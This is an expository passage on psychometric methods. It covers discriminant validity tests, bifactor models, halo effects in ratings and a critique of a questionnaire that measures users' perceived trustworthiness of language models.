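The Fornell-Larcker rule requires the average variance extracted (AVE) of both scales to exceed the squared correlation between their factors. All four loadings in the loan study are 0.8, so both AVEs are 0.64. The scales fail the test because the squared factor correlation is higher, at 0.875², or 0.77.

The rule requires a factor to explain more of the variance in its own questions than it shares with another factor. Random error lowers the first quantity, the AVE, but has already been removed from the second, so the cut-off depends on the quality of the questions. Rönkkö and Cho give two examples with three questions per scale. If the loadings are all 0.72, two factors that correlate at 0.75 fail the rule. If the loadings are all 0.92, two factors that correlate at 0.91 pass, although most researchers would worry more about the second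 pair.

The rule seldom reveals a problem because researchers often apply it wrongly, most commonly by squaring the correlation between the raw scores instead of the correlation between the factors. In the loan study, this mistake would mean comparing 0.64 with 0.47 (0.683²), and the same scales would pass. Readers who see that a questionnaire "met the Fornell-Larcker criterion" should therefore check which correlation its developers squared.

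### Comparing one factor with several

Confirmatory factor analysis tests more directly whether two measures capture different things. The researcher specifies which questions load on which factor, and software estimates the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. A one-factor model of the loan study assumes that a single opinion underlies all four answers. The best-fitting version predicts a correlation of about 0.59 for every pair of questions, which is too low within the scales and too high between them. A two-factor model reproduces the correlations exactly, with loadings of 0.8 and a factor correlation of 0.875.

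A two-factor model always fits at least as well as a one-factor model, because the one-factor model is the special case in which the factors correlate at 1. Researchers therefore test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. They calculate chi-square, a measure of misfit, for each model and take the difference. The two models in the loan study differ by one free parameter, so a difference above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

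With 200 people, the chi-square difference is about 9.3, so the researcher rejects the one-factor model. With 50 people and the same correlations, it is about 2.3, and the researcher can't reject the model. Chi-square grows with the number of people, so with a large enough survey the researcher will reject the one-factor model even when the factors correlate at 0.98. Rejecting it shows that the correlation is not exactly 1, which is much weaker than showing that people make two useful judgments. Similarly, the answers of Colquitt and Rodell's employees fitted eight factors better than fewer, but that result alone does not show how distinct the closest of the eight were.

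Rönkkö and Cho recommend testing against a lower value than 1. If the researcher fixes the factor correlation in the loan study at 0.9, the difference in chi-square with 200 people is less than 0.4. The data therefore rule out a correlation of 1 but not one of 0.9. An easier method, and the one they prefer for most researchers, is to read off the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the factor correlation and classify it as follows:

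| Upper end of the interval | Classification |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | No evidence of a problem |
| 0.8 to below 0.9 | Marginal problem |
| 0.9 to below 1 | Moderate problem |
| 1 or above | Severe problem |

The loan study has a moderate problem under the chi-square version of this scheme. In this case, Rönkkö and Cho advise researchers to check earlier studies of the same measures before treating them as distinct. Using the confidence interval instead of the estimate alone also prevents a small survey from passing by luck, because an unbiased estimate falls below the cut-off about half the time when the true correlation equals it.

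The cutoffs are conventions. Rönkkö and Cho found that researchers generally saw a problem when the corrected correlation between two measures was above 0.9 and none when it was below 0.8, but disagreed in between. One team accepted self-esteem and optimism as separate constructs at 0.83, while another criticised grit and conscientiousness as redundant at 0.84.

The factor model also has to link each question to the right factors. Rönkkö and Cho simulated two factors with a true correlation of 0.7, then let a third of the questions on one scale depend on both factors. A model that left out this overlap estimated the correlation at 0.82 on average, and at 0.89 when two thirds of the questions overlapped. A model that included the overlap estimated it at about 0.7. This matters for trustworthiness questionnaires because the standard scale for integrity includes statements about fairness. An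 analyst who assigns those statements to trustworthiness alone will make fairness and trustworthiness look more alike than they are.

When researchers don't know which questions belong together, they often begin with exploratory factor analysis, which derives the groupings from people's answers. Tolsdorf and colleagues used it in a pilot with 122 American participants, who answered workplace fairness questions adapted to AI chatbots. The questions worked acceptably as a single scale, but they didn't separate into the kinds of fairness found in the workplace research. The trust questionnaire also yielded three factors instead of its original four. Even if a scale's parts were distinct among its developers' participants, they may not be distinct for other people or systems.

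### How much a general factor explains

Several factors can fit well and still share most of their variation. *The Dimensionality of the 19-Item Copenhagen Burnout Inventory Adapted for Students* warns that models with correlated factors can obscure a general factor behind them. A bifactor model separates the two by giving each answer two loadings, as in the last of the three structures described earlier. For a fairness question, the model is:

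answer = general loading × general factor + specific loading × fairness factor + remainder

The general factor and the specific factors are uncorrelated, so the analyst can add up their contributions. The simplest summary is the explained common variance, or ECV, which *The Bifactor Structure of the Emotion Expression Scale for Children* uses to judge how close a questionnaire is to having one dimension:

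ECV = sum of squared general loadings / sum of all squared loadings

In the earlier example of nine questions, three for each construct, the general loadings are 0.7 and the specific loadings are 0.4. The ECV is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.16), or about 0.75, so the general factor accounts for about three quarters of the questions' common variance.

A related figure, omega hierarchical, describes the total score instead of the separate answers. It is the share of the variation in the total that comes from the general factor:

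omega hierarchical = (sum of general loadings)² / variance of the total score

For the nine questions, the general factor contributes (9 × 0.7)², or 39.69, to the variance of the total score. The three specific factors contribute 3 × (3 × 0.4)², or 4.32, and the remainders contribute 3.15. Omega hierarchical is therefore 39.69 / 47.16, or 0.84. By the same calculation, 64% of the variation in the score for the three fairness questions comes from the general factor, 21% from the fairness factor and 15% from the remainders.

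Researchers often call such a questionnaire "essentially unidimensional". *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* uses the term when omega hierarchical is at least 0.80 and ECV is at least 0.70, but treats both thresholds as rules of thumb. *Evaluating real-patient learning in medical education* describes a Hungarian questionnaire on medical students' placements that meets both, with an omega hierarchical of 0.87 and an ECV of 0.82.

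The nine questions on bias, fairness and trustworthiness also meet both thresholds for treating them as one dimension. Yet the HTMT for any two of the three scales is 0.49 / 0.65, or 0.75, which is below even the stricter cut-off for treating them as distinct constructs. ECV and HTMT are equal when all the general loadings are equal and all the specific loadings are equal, so any value between 0.70 and 0.85 can then support either conclusion. The 21% is more informative than either label for deciding whether to publish a separate fairness score.

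Finding a general or specific factor doesn't show what it represents. *The Dimensionality of the 12-Item General Health Questionnaire (GHQ-12)* reports that researchers have fitted specific factors for the positively and negatively phrased questions in this mental health questionnaire. These factors may reflect only the phrasing. Campbell and Fiske discuss a similar problem with the general factor in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. An analyst attributed 61% of the test's systematic variation to a general factor, about 21% to the type of question and about 11% to the subject. The general factor might have reflected practical skill from working in industrial shops, or motivation and the multiple-choice format. Campbell and Fiske concluded that it would remain uninterpretable until researchers added more different methods and more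 independent traits. A general factor in ratings of AI is just as ambiguous if every rating comes from one questionnaire.

### Across raters or across systems

All these tests start from a table of correlations, and the result depends on what each row of data represents. Suppose three people each rate three systems for fairness and trust. The first system averages 4 for fairness and 2 for trust, the second 3 and 3, and the third 2 and 4. The raters differ only in leniency, which adds −1, 0 or +1 to both of the scores they give each system. Each cell below gives fairness first and trust second.

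| | Strict rater | Middle rater | Lenient rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3, 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4, 2 |
| System B | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| System C | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2, 4 |

For any one system, raters who score fairness one point higher also score trust one point higher, so the correlation across raters is +1. But a system with an average fairness score one point higher has an average trust score one point lower, so the correlation across system averages is −1. Pooling all nine pairs of scores gives a correlation of 0 because the two patterns cancel out.

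Every rater in the table distinguishes fairness from trust, ranking the systems in one order for fairness and in the opposite order for trust. But a researcher who surveyed hundreds of such people about System A alone would find a single factor, because more lenient raters give higher scores on both measures, and might wrongly conclude that nobody could tell the two apart. The researcher could remove the differences in leniency by subtracting each rater's own average from their scores, which requires each person to rate several systems.

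The opposite mistake is also possible. If the three systems had average ratings of 2, 3 and 4 for both fairness and trust, the two measures would correlate at +1 across systems. Among the people who rated the same system, fairness and trust ratings might still be unrelated.

Whether to correlate ratings across people or across systems depends on the question. A psychologist who wants to know whether people who find a chatbot fairer also trust it more should correlate across people. Someone comparing products should correlate across systems, but will usually have much less evidence. If 300 people rate three systems, the correlation across people has 300 data points and the correlation across systems has only three.

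*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) compares ways of checking whether automatic scores for generated text agree with human ones. Researchers can pool every score, correlate across systems for each input and average the results, or correlate across inputs for each system and average those. Combining these and a fourth way of grouping the scores with three types of correlation coefficient gives twelve measures. On a set of rated summaries, no two of the twelve ranked the automatic scoring methods in quite the same order, and measures that grouped the scores differently disagreed more than those that grouped them the same way. A reported correlation of 0.9 between two scores is therefore incomplete without an explanation of how the scores were grouped.

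### What a correlation can't settle

A very high correlation does not prove that two measures capture the same thing. Rönkkö and Cho point out that biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population, although one is biological, the other is psychological, and they have different causes and consequences. The sample can also create the correlation. In a study of only blonde men and dark-haired women, hair colour and gender would be statistically indistinguishable. Similarly, if every system in a study is either both fair and reliable or neither, researchers need to add systems that have only one of the two properties, rather than more raters.

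A low correlation also doesn't prove that two measures capture different things. Rönkkö and Cho imagine one thermometer that works only above freezing and another that works only below, each showing zero when the temperature is out of its range. Both measure temperature, but their readings correlate at only about 0.45. Similarly, if a bias questionnaire distinguished only among bad systems and a fairness questionnaire only among good ones, their scores would correlate weakly even though both measured parts of the same range from bad to good.

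Two scales can also pass a cut-off without measuring what their names suggest. Suppose a "fairness" questionnaire asked mostly whether a chatbot was polite and respectful. Its scores might correlate at 0.5 with trust and pass every test above, because politeness and trust differ. But the result would not show whether people thought the chatbot's decisions were just. Adding a measure of politeness would reveal the problem, but only if the researcher thought to include one. Campbell and Fiske observe that a study can show only that a measure differs from the particular measures in the matrix.

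Meaningless survey questions can produce good statistics. In experiments by Maul, people answered questions deliberately made impossible to interpret, some about "gavagai", an invented word. The standard checks on reliability and factor structure still gave favourable results. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (2020), a follow-up study, agrees that a good fit doesn't guarantee that a factor model is appropriate, but denies that Maul's results show that factor analysis is useless. One defence of the method is that respondents may have given "gavagai" a meaning of their own and answered consistently based on it. The factor would then reflect real differences between people, but not differences in their opinions of anything called gavagai. People who each give "fair" their own meaning could likewise produce good statistics.

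## Why ratings of different qualities move together

A factor analysis can show that users who find a chatbot fair also tend to trust it, but not why. Psychologists have argued about the causes of such correlations for more than a century, mostly using ratings of soldiers, employees and teachers. Their oldest explanation is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression, or their impression of one salient trait, influences how they rate other traits.

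### How an overall impression spreads

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named halo in 1920, in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, after examining officers' ratings in the American army. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual, gives some of his figures. One judge rated 137 aviation cadets on a standard army scale, and the ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those of physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. When eight judges rated the same men, ratings of general ability as an officer correlated with ratings of flying ability at an average of 0.67.

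Leniency can't explain the single judge's correlations, because a generous judge would have raised all 137 cadets' scores by about the same amount. Either the more intelligent cadets had better physiques, or the judge's general opinion of each man influenced all of that man's scores. Thorndike favored the second explanation. According to *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), he thought raters were fundamentally unable to keep their overall feelings out of specific judgments.

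Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak form of the halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people use their overall impression to fill gaps in what they know. For example, voters who like a politician may assume they would also like policies the politician never mentions. In the strong form, the overall impression changes how people judge even things they can see for themselves.

Nisbett and Wilson tested for the strong form by filming two interviews with the same Belgian psychology instructor. In one he was warm and encouraged discussion. In the other he was cold, and said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 students watched one of the interviews. On an 8-point scale, they gave the warm instructor 5.48 for likability and the cold one 3.18. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while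 most who saw the cold one found them irritating. Opinions of his accent were evenly split after the warm interview but overwhelmingly negative after the cold one.

The instructor might simply have smiled more when he was being warm. But when 34 other students watched the interviews without sound, their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the two. (A silent film can't rule out a difference in accent.)

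Most of the students denied that liking the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version thought the influence ran the other way, and that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. So asking users whether their general opinion of a chatbot influenced their fairness ratings is unlikely to reveal a halo effect.

### True and illusory halo

Thorndike's correlations would be no error if the qualities really did go together. William Cooper's 1981 review, *Ubiquitous Halo*, separated true halo, the correlation between the qualities themselves, from illusory halo, the extra correlation that raters introduce. Tallarigo (1988), in *Rating Delay*, gives the usual calculation:

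halo error = correlation between ratings − correlation between true scores

If the actual fairness and reliability of a set of chatbots correlated at 0.4 but users' ratings of those two qualities correlated at 0.7, the halo error would be the difference, 0.3.

Cooper traced some illusory halo to raters' beliefs about which qualities belong together. Someone who thinks polite employees are usually punctual may remember a polite employee as punctual. Such beliefs affect ratings more when the rater's memory is poor or the rater barely knows the employee. Cooper also expected less halo in answers to concrete, specific questions, as Michela (2022) notes in *Toward understanding and quantifying halo in students’ evaluation of teaching*. By that reasoning, users should show less halo when they report whether a chatbot gave two applicants the same answer than when they rate how fair it is.

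But correlations among ratings also reflect real correlations among the qualities being rated. In one of Cooper's own studies, people watched videotaped employees and rated several aspects of their performance. The pattern of correlations among the ratings was much closer to the pattern among the true scores (0.89) than to people's ideas about which aspects were similar (0.55). The participants gave their ratings immediately after watching, while their memories were fresh. Users who rate a chatbot weeks after using it may rely more on their beliefs about which qualities go together.

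The "true" scores in such studies also come from people. Researchers write scripts meant to show particular levels of performance and film actors performing them. They then average the ratings of experts who study the tapes. Tallarigo reports the objection that these experts may be subject to the same distortions as ordinary raters. If so, the true scores contain some halo, and subtracting the correlation between them makes the halo error look too small.

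Later experiments cast doubt on how well correlations between ratings track the true correlations between qualities. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), people rated sets of videotapes in which the true correlations varied widely. The correlations between their ratings varied much less, and only extreme differences in the true correlations reliably affected them. Raters overestimated the correlations only when the true correlations were small. Cooper's 0.89 is consistent with this result because it concerns which pairs of qualities correlated most, not how strongly qualities correlated on average.

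In some studies, the ratings correlated less strongly than the true scores did, a result researchers called negative halo. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* (Lance, Fisicaro and Lapointe, 1990) develops a causal model to examine such results. Random error could produce them even when halo is present. Suppose the true scores for two qualities correlate at 0.7, and halo raises the correlation between raters' impressions to 0.8. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.75, they will correlate at only 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. Subtracting the true correlation of 0.7 then gives a halo error of −0.1.

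*Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* found no agreed definition of halo, and no strong relationship among the various measures of it or between those measures and the accuracy of ratings. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) called for a moratorium on using the measures as outcomes in applied research, because nobody had found a way to separate true halo from illusory halo.

Statistical correction does not avoid the problem. One proposed correction was to ask raters for an overall evaluation and remove its influence from their specific ratings. *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* argues that this also removes real information, since an employee's specific skills ought to be related to overall performance. The same objection applies to treating the general factor in a bifactor model as halo and studying only what remains. If people like a chatbot partly because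 it is fair, removing the general factor removes some of their judgment of its fairness.

### Lecture rooms and pet tigers

Cannon and Cipriani (2023), in *Quantifying halo effects in students' evaluation of teaching*, argue that measuring halo effects requires an independent measure of whatever people are rating. They found one at an Italian university, where students rated the teaching and, on the same questionnaire, whether they could see, hear and find a seat in the lecture room. The university allocated rooms roughly at random, so the true correlation between room quality and teaching quality should have been about zero. Yet students' ratings of the two correlated at between 0.26 and 0.34, and nearly all of that correlation came from the raters.

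The answers also contained real information about the rooms. In Cannon's summary, *How reliable are Student Evaluations of Teaching?*, actual room size explained 47% of the variation in answers to the room question. In a later analysis by Cannon and Cipriani, adding room size to the students' other answers raised the share of variation explained from 42% to 65% on the larger campus, but added almost nothing on the smaller one.

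Michela objects that Cooper expected little halo on concrete matters like seating, so the result is weak evidence about whether students can judge how "clear" an explanation is. He cites a study by Serra and McNeely (2020), who asked students how likely their instructor was to have a pet tiger or tears with magical healing powers. The combined answers to such questions correlated at 0.23 with the instructor's overall rating.

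These studies show that people's ratings of two qualities can correlate even when the qualities themselves don't, but they don't prove that the halo effect is the cause. If some students habitually chose higher numbers than others, their answers to any two questions would correlate positively, even if the questions were unrelated.

### Job performance

Researchers can detect halo without true scores by comparing ratings from one person with ratings from two. If one supervisor scores an employee's effort and skill, their private opinion of the employee can influence both scores. If a second supervisor scores skill instead, the first supervisor's private opinion can affect only the effort score. The effort and skill scores may correlate differently in the two cases, and that difference indicates how much each rater's own halo contributes.

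Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, combined 90 years of studies of job-performance ratings. They found that halo inflated the correlations between different aspects of performance by 33% when one supervisor gave both ratings and by 63% when one colleague gave both. A correlation of 0.5 would therefore rise to about 0.67 for a supervisor and 0.82 for a colleague. After correcting for halo and three other sources of measurement error, they still found a general factor that accounted for 60% of the total variance.

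Halo was therefore large, but it was not the only reason the ratings correlated. The 60% describes performance ratings with the estimated errors removed, not the scores employers see. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* puts the general factor's share at 27.4% for the uncorrected correlations between raters. Viswesvaran and Ones, in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, agree that individual raters' halo alone does not explain the general factor, but say there is no consensus among researchers on what the factor represents.

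Some of the correlation between ratings of different qualities could come from a halo effect that raters share. Two supervisors who have heard the same flattering story about an employee may both give high scores, and comparing their ratings won't reveal the story's influence. Ratings of AI can have the same problem, since many users know a company's reputation before they try its chatbot.

### Rival explanations

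Scores on two questionnaires can correlate because their questions partly overlap, as they do in the standard integrity scale and fairness questionnaires. This correlation comes from counting the same judgment twice, not from one judgment influencing another.

**Method variance.** Habits of answering can also link ratings of unrelated qualities. The best known is agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Others include giving generous scores and choosing the same point on every scale. *Halo Effects in Marketing Research* separates the effect of people's overall attitude on their beliefs from the effect of measurement on their answers. By that distinction, halo changes a user's belief about a chatbot's fairness, while a habit of agreeing changes only the rating.

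Ratings of different qualities could correlate across systems because some systems really are better overall. Careful testing, for example, may make a system less biased, more accurate and more reliable at once. This explanation works less well for ratings of one system. If 300 people read the same transcript, its quality can't explain why some rate it higher than others. If they each had their own conversation, though, some may have received better answers.

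**Perceived fairness can cause trust.** A loan applicant may notice that a model applies the same criteria to everyone and decide to rely on it for that reason. The applicant has made two separate judgments and has a good reason to connect them, so their correlation is not an error. It could be strong even if the applicant would distinguish fairness from trust in any other case.

Fairness heuristic theory, which the psychologists Allan Lind and Kees van den Bos helped develop, explains how fairness leads to trust. People can benefit from accepting an authority's decisions, but they also risk being exploited. They usually can't check whether the authority is trustworthy, so they judge it by its fairness instead. They form an impression of fairness quickly, often from the first procedure they encounter, and then use that impression to interpret what the authority does next.

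The theory implies that fairness matters most when people know little about the authority. *When Do We Need Procedural Fairness?* (Van den Bos, Wilke and Lind, 1998) supports this prediction. Having a say affected participants' reactions to an outcome more when they did not know whether the authority was trustworthy. People can also infer fairness from trust. A customer who has trusted a bank for twenty years but knows nothing about how its loan model works may assume that the model is fair.

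### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about three situations. In the first, researchers change one property of a system and hold everything else constant. They might make a loan model apply the same criteria to every applicant, which changes its fairness, or improve its data security, which affects its trustworthiness but hardly affects its fairness. In the second, raters have little information. In the third, some statements are worded negatively, such as "I would not rely on this model", and researchers reverse the scores for those statements before comparing them with the rest.

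| Explanation | One property changes | Information is scarce | Some statements are negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo | Ratings of other qualities change too, even irrelevant ones | Correlations rise as raters fill gaps from their overall impression | Correlations stay about the same |
| Overlapping questions | Only answers to questions about that property change, whichever questionnaire they are in | No particular change | Correlations stay the same if the content does |
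| Agreement with any statement | Only ratings of that property change | Correlations rise if unsure raters tend to agree | Correlations between positive and negative statements fall, and may change sign |
| A real general quality | Only ratings of that property change | Correlations fall as raters see less of the real differences | Correlations stay about the same |
| Fairness as a cause of trust | Greater fairness raises trust, but better data security does not raise perceived fairness | Correlations fall if raters can't see how fair the system is | Correlations stay about the same |
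| Fairness heuristic theory | Greater fairness raises trust, mostly when people can't check trustworthiness; the reverse holds when they can't see fairness | Correlations rise if raters can judge one quality but not the other | Correlations stay about the same |

Negative wording exposes some people's habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Suppose people's opinions of a model's fairness and their trust in it are unrelated. Each answer is the sum of the relevant opinion, with a variance of 1, and the person's tendency to agree, with a variance of 0.5. Two positive statements, one about fairness and one about trust, will then correlate at 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. If the trust statement is negative, people who tend to agree will agree with it too, so the correlation becomes −0.33 once the researcher reverses its scores. A trust scale with equal numbers of positive and negative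 statements would cancel the effect, leaving a correlation of zero with fairness.

The habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content matters especially for perceived bias, because the natural wording, "The chatbot is biased", is negative. The habit will make fairness and trust look more closely related than they are, but will make low bias look less closely related to fairness. A factor analysis could then separate bias from the other two qualities merely because of the wording.

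Negative wording does not remove every kind of method variance. A generous rater who agrees with "The model is fair" will disagree with "The model is unfair", so generosity still affects the scores, as does halo. Negative statements also introduce errors, because careless readers miss the word "not". As with the mental health questionnaire described earlier, a separate factor for negative statements may reflect only their phrasing.

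The predictions about scarce information are harder to test than they seem. According to *Performance Appraisal Part 2*, a textbook chapter, halo is especially likely when raters lack knowledge of the job or familiarity with the person, which is usually true of someone who has spent ten minutes with a chatbot. Giving raters more information should therefore reduce halo and lower the correlation between their ratings. But it would also let them see real differences between systems, and if good systems tend to be good in every way, this would raise the correlation. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know how the systems actually differed.

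### Observations that would identify halo

The clearest evidence of a halo effect would be a change in ratings of something that stayed the same. Suppose researchers made a loan model's decisions fairer but left its written explanations untouched. If people then rated the explanations as better written, the change could not be due to overlapping questions, a real general quality or a habit of agreeing. It also could not be due to a belief that fair systems deserve trust, since the question was about writing. A rise in trust ratings alone would be much weaker evidence, because either a halo effect or sound reasoning about fairness could produce it.

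The irrelevant quality has to be one that people can check, or the result will show only the weak form of halo. Varying the order of the questions also helps. *Evidence of halo effects in student evaluations of communication instruction* (2002) reports that answers to irrelevant questions were somewhat more closely related to ratings of the teaching when those questions came at the end of the survey. If the order changes how closely fairness ratings follow trust ratings, some of the correlation comes from the questionnaire.

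Fairness heuristic theory is harder to tell apart from the weak form of halo, because in both, people use what they know about a system to judge what they don't know. Under either explanation, telling people how trustworthy a system is should reduce the effect of fairness on trust. A better test is to make something unrelated to fairness more pleasant, such as the design of the chat window, while leaving people uncertain about the system's trustworthiness. If there is a halo effect, they should trust the system more. Fairness heuristic theory predicts this only if the new design also makes the system seem fairer, so researchers should measure perceived fairness as well.

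To find out whether perceived fairness influences trust or the reverse, researchers have to change each separately. If making a system fairer raises trust, but improving its data security doesn't change perceived fairness, then fairness influences trust and not the reverse. If each change affects both ratings, the cause could be either a halo effect or substitution in both directions, and ratings of an irrelevant quality would again help distinguish them.

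Halo can also operate alongside the other causes. *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error* (Solomonson and Lance, 1997) found that raters of job performance used both their memories of what employees had done and their general impressions, and that the two influences were independent. The general impression affected ratings of all aspects of performance about equally, even though the true correlations between those aspects varied widely. An improvement in fairness might therefore raise the fairness rating by two points and every other rating by half a point. This would show that people can distinguish fairness from the other qualities and that halo still affects their ratings.

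Researchers who can't change the systems can use separate groups of raters instead. One group rates the fairness of thirty chatbots, another rates their trustworthiness, and the researchers correlate the two sets of average ratings across the chatbots. No individual's general opinion or habit of agreeing can link the two sets, because nobody rates both qualities. A high correlation could still have several explanations: overlapping questions, real differences in quality, an effect of fairness on trust that occurs even when raters aren't asked about fairness, or a reputation that both groups had heard about. Removing the chatbots' names would reduce the influence of reputation if the raters couldn't recognise the systems from their style.

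## A trustworthiness questionnaire on which fairness did not separate

Ratings of language models can correlate as strongly as Thorndike's ratings of cadets did. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, asked 752 British users to rate the language model they used most on eight qualities, one of which was being "unbiased and fair". A single factor accounted for most of what the answers had in common, and the answer about bias and fairness correlated with it about as strongly as the others did. This is weak evidence that people have one general opinion of a chatbot, because the PT-LLM-8 questionnaire could hardly have produced a separate fairness factor even if respondents had separate opinions of fairness.

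The figures below come from the preprint. The journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2026, according to Bournemouth University's staff page *Dr Ala Yankouskaya*.

### Eight dimensions, one statement each

The eight qualities come from TrustLLM, a framework for testing language models that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. It draws on more than 600 studies and divides a model's trustworthiness into truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. Its developers also tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets, so TrustLLM is about how models behave rather than how people perceive them.

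Yankouskaya and colleagues turned each dimension into one statement about what users expect from their model. They replaced machine ethics with compliance with laws and regulations because they doubted that users could judge a model's ethics reliably. Every statement begins "I trust my primary LLM will", and people rate it from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The table paraphrases the statements and gives their loadings in each half of the sample.

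| Dimension | What users trust the model to do | Average answer | Loading, exploratory half | Loading, confirmatory half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Give accurate, reliable information | 7.07 | 0.851 | 0.746 |
| Privacy | Keep personal data secure | 5.93 | 0.758 | 0.664 |
| Fairness | Give unbiased and fair responses | 6.78 | 0.812 | 0.725 |
| Safety | Avoid harmful content | 7.50 | 0.725 | 0.651 |
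| Robustness | Perform well across topics | 7.95 | 0.782 | 0.755 |
| Transparency | Explain how it produces responses | 7.30 | 0.764 | 0.685 |
| Accountability | Use feedback to fix errors and biases | 7.22 | 0.662 | 0.646 |
| Laws and regulations | Comply with them | 7.65 | 0.791 | 0.744 |

The researchers split the participants at random into two halves of 376, looked for a structure in one half and tested it in the other. In the exploratory half, they calculated eigenvalues, which show how much of the variation in the answers each of several independent dimensions accounts for. The eigenvalues for eight answers add up to 8. The first was 5.15, or 64.3% of the total, and the second was only 0.67. The second factor was also too weak to distinguish from what random data would produce.

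Across all 752 participants, the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.90 and an average variance extracted (AVE) of 0.552, so the factor explained, on average, a little over half of the variation in answers to each question. In the confirmatory half, the squared loadings averaged 0.495, just below the 0.50 that the researchers treat as sufficient.

### Why alpha does not show one dimension

The reliability figure is Cronbach's alpha, which researchers often cite as a sign that a questionnaire measures one thing. For standardized answers, the formula is:

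alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them. The eight PT-LLM-8 answers correlate at 0.55 on average, so alpha is 4.4 / 4.85, or 0.907. Forty questions with an average correlation of only 0.2 would give an alpha of 0.91.

The formula uses only the average correlation, so alpha does not depend on how the correlations are arranged. Suppose the eight questions formed two groups of four, with correlations of 0.70 within each group and 0.4375 between the groups. Of the 28 pairs of questions, 12 are within a group and 16 are between groups, so the average is (12 × 0.70 + 16 × 0.4375) / 28, which is again 0.55, and alpha is still 0.907. But the factors underlying the two groups correlate at 0.4375 / 0.70, or 0.625, and most researchers would accept them as distinct.

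A high alpha and several factors can occur together in real data. *The Influence of Prior Perception, Attitude, and Immediate Knowledge of AI*, a study of adolescents' job preferences, used ten questions about trust in AI. Their alpha was 0.93, but a model with separate factors for competence, benevolence and integrity also fitted the answers well.

The share of variation on the first dimension has the same weakness. The first eigenvalue is 4.85, or 61% of the total, both in the two-group example and in a questionnaire where every pair of answers correlates at 0.55. The second eigenvalue is 1.35 in the two-group example but 0.45 in the one-group questionnaire. The PT-LLM-8's second eigenvalue is 0.67, much closer to the one-group value. This is good evidence against two large, loosely related groups of opinions, and much stronger evidence than alpha provides.

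### What one question per quality can't show

The second eigenvalue would not show a separate opinion of fairness, though, because a factor is something that several answers share. With only one fairness question, anything specific to fairness is grouped with random error in the variance the factors don't explain.

Suppose two groups of users answer eight questions about a model, each on a different quality. In both groups, a general opinion of the model explains 55% of the variation in each answer. In the first group, a separate opinion of that quality explains another 35% and random error explains 10%, so these users distinguish all eight qualities. In the second group, the remaining 45% is all random error, so these users distinguish none of them. Both groups produce a correlation of 0.55 between every pair of answers, the same alpha and the same eigenvalues, so no factor analysis of the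 eight answers could tell the groups apart.

Correcting for random error would reveal the difference between the two sets of users. Opinions of fairness and accuracy correlate at 0.55 / 0.90, or 0.61, in the first set and at 0.55 / 0.55, or 1, in the second. But the correction requires the reliability of each answer, which researchers can't estimate from one question asked once. A second, equally good fairness question would let them estimate it for fairness, because answers to the two questions would correlate at 0.90 in the first set and 0.55 in the second.

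*Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study based on a national survey in China, measured trust with six questions, including two on competence but only one each on benevolence and integrity. The two competence questions were only weakly related, perhaps because one was about wariness and was reverse-scored. The benevolence question could have had an equally serious problem, but the scale had no second benevolence question to compare it with.

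The PT-LLM-8 results do put an upper limit on how distinct the fairness answers could be. Squaring the fairness loadings shows that the general factor explains 66% of the variation in those answers in the exploratory half and 53% in the confirmatory half. A separate opinion of fairness could therefore account for at most 34% of the variation in the exploratory half and 47% in the confirmatory half, and possibly none.

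### The wording of the statements

The fairness statement combines bias and fairness, so a user who thinks a chatbot leans towards one party's views but treats all its users justly has to give one rating for both. The PT-LLM-8 therefore provides no evidence on whether people distinguish bias from fairness. Bias also appears in the accountability statement, which mentions feedback on "errors and biases". By contrast, *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, a study of how people judge speakers in arguments, used separate scales from "unfair" to "fair" and from "biased" to "unbiased", so an analyst could at least correlate the two.

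Both questionnaires include fairness as part of trustworthiness. The PT-LLM-8's one-factor result therefore shows only that answers about fairness correlate with answers about accuracy, privacy and the other items, not that fairness and trustworthiness are the same.

A further problem is that all eight statements begin "I trust my primary LLM will", although Yankouskaya and colleagues distinguish trust from perceived trustworthiness and object that existing questionnaires mostly measure trust. Participants also rated their overall trust in their model just before rating its qualities, so someone who had answered 8 could easily have let that number guide the next eight answers. All the statements are positive and use the same response scale, so method variance could also have raised every correlation.

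However, participants did not simply repeat one number, since their average answer was two points higher for performance across topics than for data security. But people who scored accuracy higher also tended to score data security higher, with a correlation of 0.66. Users can check some of a chatbot's facts but can hardly see what the company does with their data. Many may have inferred good data security from good answers, as the weak form of halo would predict, or relied on the company's reputation to judge both.

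### Three unexplained correlations

The researchers also had to add three residual correlations to make the one-factor model fit. Each lets two answers correlate in a way that the general factor doesn't explain. A plain one-factor model of eight answers has 20 degrees of freedom (28 correlations minus eight loadings), while the model tested in the confirmatory half had 17. The preprint describes the additions as justified but doesn't name the three pairs of statements.

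The researchers examined which additions would most improve the fit. If they chose the three pairs that way, they used the confirmatory half both to build the model and to test it, which weakens the test.

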